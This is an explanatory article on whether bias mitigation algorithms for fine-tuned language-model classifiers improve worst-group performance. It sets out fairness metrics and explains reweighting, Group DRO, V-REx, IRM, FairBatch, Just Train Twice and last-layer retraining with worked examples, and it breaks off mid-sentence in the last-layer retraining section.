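# Do bias mitigation algorithms for fine-tuned language models improve worst-group performance?

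## What does it mean for a classifier to serve one group worse?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as toxic or not toxic for an online comment, one of twenty-eight occupations for a short biography, or approval or dismissal for a court appeal. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model already trained on large amounts of general text and training it further on labelled examples of the task. The resulting classifier often makes more mistakes on texts connected with some demographic groups than on others. Researchers have proposed many bias mitigation algorithms, which aim to reduce these differences during training by changing the data, the training objective or the model's internal representations. An algorithm can reduce the difference between groups without improving results for the worst-served group, and the reverse can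 also happen.

Someone who needs labels can also send each text to a large general-purpose model with a written instruction. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared this approach with small further-trained models on four benchmarks with fixed labels, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories. The small models matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at much lower cost and with faster answers. Stronger general-purpose models have appeared since, so the accuracy comparison is more dated than the small models' practical advantage, which is that a firm can run one on its own machines and keep a fixed version of it.

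### From a pretrained model to a classifier

The standard example is BERT, a language model from Google introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its first stage of training, pretraining, needs no human labels. Pretraining picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, masks most of them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The smaller version has 110 million parameters and the larger 340 million.

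The second stage is fine-tuning: further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. The developer puts a special marker in front of each text, and the model's last layer turns that marker into a list of numbers, $C$, which represents the text as a whole. A single new layer with weights $W$, one row for each possible label, converts $C$ into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

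The softmax function turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training shifts all the parameters, old and new, a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues report that, starting from the pretrained model, every result in their paper can be reproduced within an hour on a single specialised Google processor. A variant that takes even less compute uses a frozen encoder, a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed while training changes only a small classifier on top.

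### How a low average hides a badly served group

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over all $N$ training examples, where $x_i$ is a text and $y_i$ its correct label:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Groups appear nowhere in the formula. They come into view if one sorts the examples by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as gender, age or ethnicity by which people are divided into groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data and has an average loss of $R_g$, the overall average is

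$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g R_g(\theta)$$

and a small group has a small weight in it. Suppose that a classifier errs on 5% of texts from a group that supplies 95% of the data, and on 40% of texts from a group that supplies the other 5%. Its overall error rate is 6.75%, which looks respectable. Halving the small group's errors would lower the overall rate by one percentage point. So would cutting the large group's error rate from 5% to just under 4%, and nothing in the objective favours the first of these improvements over the second. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the resulting pattern of low average loss and high minority loss "representation disparity". They add that it can grow with time: people whom a system serves badly stop using it, their share of the next round of training data falls, and the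 retrained system serves them worse.

A group's small weight in training is one reason a model can serve it worse. Another is that the model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer for most examples and the wrong one for a minority. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In their data, words such as "never" and "nobody" usually signal a contradiction. Pairs that contain such a word but where one sentence still follows from the other are rare, making up 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 82.5% of test examples right overall, but only 65.7% in the worst of the six combinations of label and negation. On the training examples, it scored at least 99.9% even in its worst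 combination. The model had therefore fitted practically all the rare training examples, and its errors on new ones came from a failure to generalise rather than from fitting the common examples at their expense.

Language can also differ between groups. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) compared tweets in language associated with African-American neighbourhoods to tweets in language associated with white ones. A large English dictionary lacked 79.1% of the words most typical of the African-American-associated tweets and 58.2% of those most typical of the white-associated tweets. Existing tools for identifying a text's language and parsing its grammar did worse on the African-American-associated tweets, as one would expect of tools developed mostly from mainstream written English.

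### Measuring performance for each group

A group $g$ is all the test examples that share one value of a protected attribute. A cell is all the test examples that share both a group and a correct label $c$, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. All the measures below start from the same table, which lists the classifier's score in each cell.

Accuracy is the plainest score. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the correct one and $G$ for the group, the accuracy for a group is the share of its examples that the classifier gets right:

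$$\text{Acc}_g = P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid G = g)$$

Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A classifier that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but misses everyone who has the cancer.

The true positive rate, also called recall, avoids this by looking at one cell at a time. It is the share of examples with correct label $c$ that the classifier does label $c$:

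$$\text{TPR}_{c,g} = P(\hat{Y} = c \mid Y = c,\, G = g)$$

The cancer classifier has a true positive rate of zero for the label "cancer". When there are only two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic, the true positive rate for "non-toxic" is also called the true negative rate. The false positive rate is 100% minus the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags.

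Recall has a weakness of its own, because a classifier that flags everything never misses a toxic comment. Precision is the share of the examples labelled $c$ that deserve the label. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 averages F1 over all $C$ labels, giving a rare label as much weight as a common one:

$$\text{F1}_c = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}_c \cdot \text{recall}_c}{\text{precision}_c + \text{recall}_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{F1}_c$$

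If 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a classifier that labels them all harmless is 95% accurate. Its F1 is about 0.97 for the harmless label and zero for the toxic one, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.49. Macro-F1 can be computed separately on each group's examples and used like any other group score.

### From scores to gaps

A group gap is a measure of how far such scores differ between groups. If $M_g$ is the score for group $g$, the simplest version is best minus worst:

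$$\text{gap} = \max_g M_g - \min_g M_g$$

Other studies use the standard deviation of the group scores, or their average distance from the mean. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists nine ways of combining groups and three of combining labels, all used in published work, and the choice can change which method ranks best. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) give a general definition in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, under which a model satisfies group fairness if the chosen score differs by no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$ between any two groups. They call the choice of score "subjective and contextual".

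The most influential choice comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their example is lending. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Extended to any number of labels, it asks that for a given correct label $c$ each group has the same true positive rate:

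$$\text{TPR}_{c,g} = \text{TPR}_{c,g'} \quad \text{for all groups } g, g'$$

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of who would repay. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, and that a lender could meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, but so does a lender that refuses everyone, because the true positive rate is then zero for every group.

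With many labels there is a gap for every label, and researchers usually want one number. For occupations, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, defined the gender gap for occupation $c$ as the true positive rate for women minus that for men:

$$\text{Gap}_c = \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}}$$

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, then combined the gaps by taking their root mean square:

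$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{Gap}_c^2}$$

They squared the gaps because they cared more about large ones. Gaps of 6, 6 and 6 points have a root mean square of 6, while gaps of 2, 2 and 14 points have the same average but a root mean square of 8.2. Squaring also removes the sign, so the result doesn't show which gender the classifier served worse in each occupation. Nor does it show how well the classifier did on either gender.

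Worst-group performance keeps the level and drops the comparison. It is the lowest score in the table:

$$M_{\text{worst}} = \min_g M_g \qquad \text{or, over cells,} \qquad \min_{c,g} M_{c,g}$$

Taking the minimum over groups can give a much higher score than taking it over cells. If 90% of a group's comments are harmless, and a classifier gets 95% of the harmless ones and 25% of the toxic ones right, the group's accuracy is 88% but its worst cell is 25%. Sagawa and colleagues take the minimum over cells. So does *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks whose score for toxic-comment detection is the lowest true positive or true negative rate across eight identities.

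### Three models

Suppose an ordinary fine-tuned model scores 90 on one group and 70 on another of equal size, and two bias mitigation algorithms produce models A and B.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap (best minus worst) | Standard deviation | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 70 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| A | 70 | 68 | 69 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| B | 92 | 76 | 84 | 16 | 8 | 76 |

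Model A has by far the smallest gap, measured as either the difference or the standard deviation, but it scores 20 points lower than before on group 1 and 2 points lower on group 2. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this kind of change levelling down. Model B leaves most of the gap in place but raises the score of group 2, the worse-served group, by 6 points. An article that reported only gaps would present A as the success. The gap can even widen while the worse-served group improves. If B had scored 98 on group 1 and 76 on group 2, the gap would have grown to 22 points with the same benefit to group 2.

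### Parity and the position of the worst-off

The two kinds of measure reflect two ideals. Under parity, a classifier should work equally well for everyone, so the relation between groups is what matters. Under max-min, the lowest score should be as high as possible. Han and colleagues conclude that someone who cares about parity should report gaps or ratios, and someone who cares about the worst-off group should report scores.

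The case for parity is strongest where people compete for the same thing. If recruiters use a classifier to find surgeons, raising the share of women it finds from 55% to 60% matters little to a woman surgeon when it finds 75% of the men. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such a gap compounds an existing imbalance. If 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, the classifier finds 120 women and 600 men, so the share of women falls from 20% of all surgeons to under 17% of those found. Parity is also a natural goal for classifiers used in courts. In *FairLex*, a benchmark of legal cases, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) define a fair classifier as one that performs similarly across all groups, arguing that equality before the law requires this of the tools lawyers and judges use.

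Max-min comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges a society's arrangements by how well the least advantaged fare under them. Hashimoto and colleagues apply this to machine learning by treating accuracy as a resource to distribute. The idea fits best where one person's good result takes nothing from anyone else, as with medical screening or a filter that should leave harmless comments alone. In such cases it is hard to see whom model A benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that parity measures account only for equality and omit welfare, meaning how well off people are in absolute terms, and priority, the extra weight that the worst-off might deserve.

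Max-min also ignores how well a model does for every group except the lowest-scoring one. It rates model B the same as a model that scores 76 on both groups, although B scores 16 points higher for group 1 and the same for group 2. And the lowest-scoring group isn't always the one that society disadvantages. In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the classifier did better on women relative to men in occupations with more women, so which gender it serves worse depends on the occupation.

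Authors cite Rawls in support of different ideals. Chalkidis and colleagues cite him in support of equal performance, while Hashimoto and colleagues cite him in support of prioritising the worst-off. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes Rawlsian fairness as maximising the outcomes of the worst-performing group, but then proposes to achieve it by minimising the variance of the groups' average outcomes, which is a different goal. The variances in the table above are 100 for the baseline, 1 for A and 64 for B, so the survey's formula selects model A, even though its worst-served group does worse than the worst-served group under either alternative.

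### Authors, people described and people mentioned

A text can belong to a group in more than one way, and datasets in this field differ in which way they use. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the gender of the person speaking, the person addressed and the person spoken about. In that paper, a classifier trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time on that task, but 47% of the time, roughly chance, on the gender of the person spoken about.

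In some datasets, the groups are made up of authors. Blodgett and colleagues, for example, collected tweets without asking users who they were. They used each tweet's wording and census figures for the neighbourhood it came from to estimate how closely each user's language aligned with African-American English. The estimate concerns dialect, and they point out that not all African-Americans speak it and some of its speakers are not African-American. A classifier that does badly on tweets in this dialect serves people badly because of how they write.

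In other datasets, the groups consist of people the text describes. De-Arteaga and colleagues labeled each biography in their dataset with its subject's gender, which they inferred from the pronouns. Many subjects presumably wrote their own biographies in the third person, but the researchers could not be sure. *FairLex* labels court cases by the applicant's gender and age or the defendant's gender, though a judge or clerk wrote the text. It also groups cases by non-demographic attributes, such as the region they came from or their area of law.

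The loosest connection between a comment and a group is that the comment mentions the group. In the toxic-comment data of *WILDS*, a comment belongs to the group "Muslim" if it mentions Muslims, whoever wrote it and whatever it is about. One comment can belong to several groups, so a question about what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing counts towards both. A comment that praises somebody's father counts as "male". If a classifier flags harmless comments that mention Muslims, the people who wrote them lose their comments, whether or not they are Muslim, and the subject becomes harder for anyone to discuss. A low score for "Muslim" in such data is therefore evidence about how the classifier treats a topic, but we can't tell from these labels how it treats Muslim users.

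## How do methods that reweight groups work?

In ordinary fine-tuning, a group's weight in the average loss equals its share of the data. The methods in this section change the weights. Most of them minimise some version of

$$\sum_{g} w_g R_g(\theta)$$

where $R_g$ is again the average loss on group $g$, and the weights $w_g$ no longer have to match the group sizes. A developer can set the weights before training by counting examples, adjust them during training as the losses change, or infer them from the mistakes of a first model. The architecture stays the same, and the finished classifier can label a text without knowing its group. (Adversarial and projection methods, by contrast, try to remove group information from the model's internal representations.)

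### Balancing the data by counting

The simplest methods need only the number of training examples in each group. Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier to tell surgeons from nurses and has 1,000 short biographies: 40 of women surgeons, 160 of men surgeons, 80 of men nurses and 720 of women nurses.

Downsampling discards examples from the larger cells. Cutting every cell to the size of the smallest leaves 40 biographies in each, or 160 in all. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that equalises the groups within each label but keeps the original ratio between labels. Here it would keep 20 women and 20 men surgeons, and 80 women and 80 men nurses. This keeps slightly more data overall but halves the rarest cell. Both versions discard at least 80% of the biographies.

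Group-balanced sampling keeps all the data and changes how often training draws each example. Every batch, meaning the handful of examples behind one update of the model, contains equal numbers from each group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write the resulting objective as the plain average of the $K$ group losses:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} R_g(\theta)$$

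A developer can balance cells in the same way. In the example, 1,000 draws would then include each woman surgeon's biography 6.25 times on average and each woman nurse's 0.35 times.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually one inversely proportional to the size of its cell, without changing how examples are sampled. On average, it affects an update in the same way as balanced sampling, but a rare example produces occasional large steps instead of frequent small ones. Sagawa and colleagues implemented their reweighted baseline by sampling because an earlier comparison had found this more effective than similar techniques.

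Whichever technique developers use, they have to decide what to balance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compare several options. One can balance the groups, balance the groups within each label, or balance all the cells jointly. With $N$ examples, $C$ labels and $K$ groups, and with $n_g$, $n_c$ and $n_{c,g}$ for the number of examples in a group, label and cell, the weights are

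$$w^{\text{group}} = \frac{N}{K\, n_g}, \qquad w^{\text{within label}} = \frac{n_c}{K\, n_{c,g}}, \qquad w^{\text{joint}} = \frac{N}{C K\, n_{c,g}}$$

For the 1,000 biographies this gives:

| Cell | Examples | Groups balanced | Groups balanced within each label | Cells balanced jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women surgeons | 40 | 0.66 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Men surgeons | 160 | 2.08 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
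| Men nurses | 80 | 2.08 | 5.00 | 3.13 |
| Women nurses | 720 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Balancing the groups alone backfires here. Most of the biographies are of women, so every biography of a woman loses weight, including those of women surgeons, who are the rarest. Women's share of the total weight on surgeons falls from 20% to about 7%, which strengthens the association between surgeons and men that the developer presumably wanted to weaken. Balancing within each label removes the association and leaves nurses with four times the weight of surgeons. Joint balance also equalises the labels, but it puts extreme weights on examples in small cells. If the data included only two women surgeons among 1,000 biographies, joint balance would count each of their biographies 125 times, along with any labelling error or oddity in it.

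Han and colleagues recommend balancing groups within each label as a proxy for equal opportunity, because the average loss on each combination of label and group is an estimate of the negative logarithm of its true positive rate. But training still minimises an average. Losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two groups give the same average as 0.5 on both, so balancing doesn't directly target the gap between groups or the worst group's loss. It helps a group that does badly because it is small, but it can't give extra weight to a large group that is hard, and it may give a lot of weight to a small group that was already easy.

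### Group DRO: following the losses

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, sets the weights by loss instead of size. Its objective is the highest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

This is the max-min ideal applied to training. One could simply train on whichever group is worst at the moment, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable in some settings. They start from an equivalent form,

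$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g R_g(\theta)$$

in which the weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and must add up to one. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group, so the two objectives have the same value. The advantage of the second is that $q$ can move gradually. In the batch version, training goes as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight, $q_g = 1/K$.
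2. Compute the average loss $R_g$ of each group on the current batch.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta R_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Update the model to reduce $\sum_g q_g R_g$, and go back to step 2 with a new batch.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, each group's weight starts at 0.5, and the step size is 1. Step 3 changes the weights to $0.5 \times e^{0.4} \approx 0.746$ and $0.5 \times e^{0.9} \approx 1.230$. Step 4 divides each by their sum, 1.976, which gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would give 0.27 and 0.73.

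Real step sizes are much smaller. At 0.01, a single update would move the weights only to about 0.499 and 0.501, and matching the update in the example would take a hundred of them. The weights therefore reflect a history of losses and not just the latest batch. A group's weight keeps growing relative to another's for as long as its loss is higher. (Chalkidis and colleagues, who applied the method to court cases, print the update without a step size, which taken literally sets it to 1.) Sagawa and colleagues report that the extra bookkeeping changes running time by less than 5% compared with ordinary training.

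For convex losses, those with a single valley, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights can match the result of Group DRO. Neural networks have no such guarantee. In their counterexample, a model with one parameter is trained on two examples. One value of the parameter keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average of the losses gives a value at which one example has a loss of 1.0. On the sentence-pair task described earlier, weighting by inverse frequency, the usual choice of fixed weights, left accuracy in the worst cell slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning, while Group DRO raised it by about 11 percentage points.

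Group DRO also has drawbacks. Only the highest loss counts towards the objective, so a change that lowers the worst group's loss from 0.90 to 0.89 is an improvement even if it raises the other group's loss from 0.4 to 0.8. A group's loss may also be high because its texts are ambiguous or its labels are unreliable, in which case the group's weight will keep growing even though more training can do little to help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a known remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from each group's loss before taking the maximum so that a noisy group doesn't dominate, but someone has to choose the baselines.

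Because large networks can fit even the rare training examples almost perfectly, the method needs early stopping or another restraint on fitting. Sagawa and colleagues also offer a correction for small groups, whose training losses tend to be too optimistic. It adds a term that shrinks with the number of examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ R_g(\theta) + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $a$ is a constant that the developer tunes. They tested the correction on Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. One model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. With $a = 2$, which worked best, the correction adds about 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498 images). With $a = 4$,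 the correction was too large, and small groups did better while large ones did worse.

### Which groups to protect

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and its result depends on how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues group examples by both attribute and outcome, while Chalkidis and colleagues group court cases by attribute alone. Each group's loss in the court cases is therefore an average over all outcomes, which can hide a high loss on one of them.

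Classifying toxic comments poses another problem, because the basic algorithm assumes that each example belongs to one group, but a comment can mention several identities. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training Group DRO on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any listed identity. This protects comments that mention some identity, but it pools comments about Muslims with comments about Christians. If the classifier does worst on harmless comments about one religion, the algorithm cannot upweight them separately.

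Group DRO can still help when the groups are inexact and include irrelevant attributes, at least if one of the attributes is a close stand-in for the right one. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, and trained on all 64 resulting groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same regularisation.

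Without such a stand-in, reweighting can make results worse. Alloula and colleagues tested two reweighting methods, balanced sampling and Group DRO, with 15 different groupings on image and text data that contained a known shortcut. Some groupings led to worse results than no mitigation. A chest X-ray classifier that performed better on one sex inspired their design. Balancing its training data by sex had not helped. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and wires as signs of disease, that these appeared at different rates in men and women, and that performance was equal once the test images were balanced for drains and wires. A performance gap between two groups therefore doesn't show that those are the right groups to reweight.

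### V-REx and IRM: penalties on differences between groups

V-REx adds a penalty to the loss when groups fare differently. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced it, and Chalkidis and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{V-REx}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda \, \text{Var}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It targets the gap. For two groups of equal size with losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.65 and the variance 0.0625. Taking the gradient shows that V-REx, too, amounts to reweighting. With $\bar{R}$ for the mean of the group losses, each of $K$ equally large groups has an effective weight of

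$$w_g = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{2\lambda}{K}\left(R_g - \bar{R}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Unlike the weights in Group DRO, these can become negative. In this example, the better-served group's weight is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, and the updates then push that group's loss up. A large enough $\lambda$ can even make the objective lower for a model that is worse for every group. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective is 1.275 for losses of 0.4 and 0.9, but only 1.0 for a model with a loss of 1.0 on both groups. Minimising this objective can therefore lead to levelling down, and only a moderate $\lambda$ prevents it.

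*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its methods may raise the loss where it is lowest. It accepts this because it aims for a model that works in settings unlike those of training. One experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does, though by a different amount in each portion of the data, and in the test set the relation between colour and label is reversed. Pushing the losses together makes the model rely on shape instead of colour, which lowers accuracy in training but raises it in the test. This trade-off is less useful for a classifier whose test data contain the same groups in the same circumstances as in training. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a group that the model has learned badly from one whose labels are noisy, and may make predictions equally bad for both. *Risk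 Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) criticises V-REx for lacking a theoretical justification and proposes a slightly different penalty.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, aims at features instead of losses. Arjovsky and colleagues explain it with photographs of cows. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows varies from country to country, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" doesn't. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on top of which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every environment at once:

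$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{g} R_g(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_g(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } g$$

In work on fairness, demographic groups take the place of the countries. Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every group again each time the representation changed. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{g} \left[ R_g(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_g(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

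Now $\Phi$ is the entire model, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's scores, fixed at 1. The gradient is zero for a group if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce that group's loss.

For instance, suppose the word "caring" appears in as many biographies of women as of men, and that 90% of these women but 60% of these men are nurses. A model that relies on the word gives each of them a 75% probability of being a nurse. That is correct on average, so changing it would not reduce the ordinary loss. However, the score should be higher for the women and lower for the men. The gradients for the two groups are about −0.16 and +0.16, which cancel out in an average. The penalty squares them first, so each contributes about 0.03. Relying less on "caring" reduces the penalty.

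IRM therefore targets neither the gap nor the worst group. If men's biographies were shorter and less informative, their loss could stay higher without any penalty. This is an advantage over V-REx when one group really is harder to classify. IRM's weakness is that its penalty is poor at detecting predictions that are not invariant. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) shows a case in which the penalty is close to zero even though the model's predictions are not invariant. The same paper cites a guarantee for linear classifiers that holds only if there are fewer misleading correlations than environments. With gender as the attribute there are two environments, so the guarantee would cover only one misleading correlation, and a biography contains many.

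### FairBatch and the equal-opportunity penalties

V-REx compares whole groups. Equal opportunity is about groups that share a correct label, and two methods build it into training directly.

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, do this through sampling. In the example of the 1,000 biographies, ordinary sampling draws women surgeons 4% of the time and men surgeons 16%. FairBatch holds the total for surgeons at 20% and moves the boundary between the two. After each epoch, or pass through the data, it compares the losses $R_{c,g}$ of the two cells. If women surgeons have the higher loss, their share grows by a fixed step, say to 4.5%, and the men's shrinks to 15.5%. With $s$ for the women's share and $\beta$ for the step, the rule is

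$$s \leftarrow s + \beta \cdot \text{sign}\left(R_{\text{surgeon, women}} - R_{\text{surgeon, men}}\right)$$

Each step is the same size regardless of how large the difference is, and the share reverses direction when the order of the losses flips. Roh and colleagues prove that this finds the share that minimizes the difference under conditions that convex models usually meet, but their proof doesn't cover non-convex models, which include fine-tuned language models. A developer can add the method to existing code by changing one line.

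FairBatch targets the gap between groups, but its design limits levelling down. A group's sampling share can't fall below zero, so training may ignore men surgeons but never pushes the model to get them wrong. Attributes with many groups are harder to handle. To save computation, the implementation compares each group only with the next on a list, so eight groups need 7 comparisons instead of 28. If each neighbouring pair differs by one point, the first and last groups can differ by seven.

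Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, put the differences in the loss function instead. Their class-wise penalty compares the loss of each cell, $R_{c,g}$, with the loss of everyone who has the same correct label, $R_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{g} \left| R_{c,g} - R_c \right|$$

A global version replaces $R_c$ with the average loss over all examples. This also penalises differences between labels, so training also focuses on occupations that the classifier recognises poorly in both women and men.

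For two groups, Shen and colleagues show that the class-wise penalty has a simple effect on the weights. A cell's weight is its share of the data, plus $\lambda$ if it is the worse-served group for its label and minus $\lambda$ if it is the better-served one:

$$w_{c,g} = \frac{n_{c,g}}{N} \pm \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight of women surgeons rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and that of men surgeons falls from 0.16 to 0.06. The weights switch as soon as the order of the losses reverses. Shen and colleagues see the lack of upper and lower bounds on their weights as an advantage over FairBatch, because it gives more freedom in trading accuracy against fairness. But without a lower bound, weights can become negative, as in V-REx. With $\lambda = 0.2$, men surgeons have a weight of −0.04, so training raises their loss as long as it is lower than that of women surgeons.

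The penalty also only approximates equal opportunity, because it compares losses instead of true positive rates. If a classifier gives the label "surgeon" a probability of 0.6 for every woman surgeon and 0.95 for every man surgeon, both true positive rates are 100%. But the losses are 0.51 and 0.05, so the penalty remains, and making the model less confident about the men would reduce it.

### Just Train Twice: using a first model's mistakes

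Every method so far needs to know the group of every training example. For toxic comments, that means paying people to mark all the identities each comment mentions. Just Train Twice, or JTT, does without these labels in training. Liu and colleagues first train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a second model on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times, so that the loss is

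$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The idea is that a briefly trained model learns easy shortcuts first and makes mistakes on examples where those shortcuts fail. If it has learned to associate mentions of gay people with toxicity, harmless comments that mention them end up in the error set, and the second model trains on those comments more often.

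Liu and colleagues checked this afterwards using the group labels they had withheld. In toxic comments, the group on which the ordinary model did worst made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the error set, which contained 97% of that group's examples. For sentence pairs, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, and the error set contained 67% of its examples. So the method does find the right examples, along with many more from other groups. When they swapped every Waterbirds image in the error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method evidently depends on how many examples from each group the set contains, not on which ones.

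JTT is sensitive to how long the first stage trains. A first model that trains for too long fits all the training data and leaves no errors for the second stage to use, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. Updating the error set during training doesn't solve the problem. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10 epochs, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. Mislabeled examples also cause problems, because a good model's predictions disagree with the incorrect labels, so JTT treats these examples as errors and repeats them.

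JTT also needs some group labels. The developer chooses the length of the first stage and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data, which must therefore have group labels. Only this choice directs the method at the worst group, since the loss itself doesn't use groups. The validation set can be small, and on Waterbirds 119 labelled images were enough.

### Deep feature reweighting: retraining the last layer

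Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that using examples with group labels only for tuning may waste them. They propose training on these examples, but changing only the model's last layer. They call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

Last-layer retraining rests on the hypothesis that an ordinary model learns the features that matter for every group, but its last layer gives too much weight to misleading features. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) states this hypothesis, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds. They found that an ordinary model could recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one. The model scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds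 with plain grey, nearly as well as a model trained on data without the background shortcut (94.7%).

The procedure has two stages. The developer fine-tunes the whole model in the ordinary way, without group labels. Then the developer freezes everything except the last layer, discards that layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset $\hat{D}$ in which all groups have the same size:

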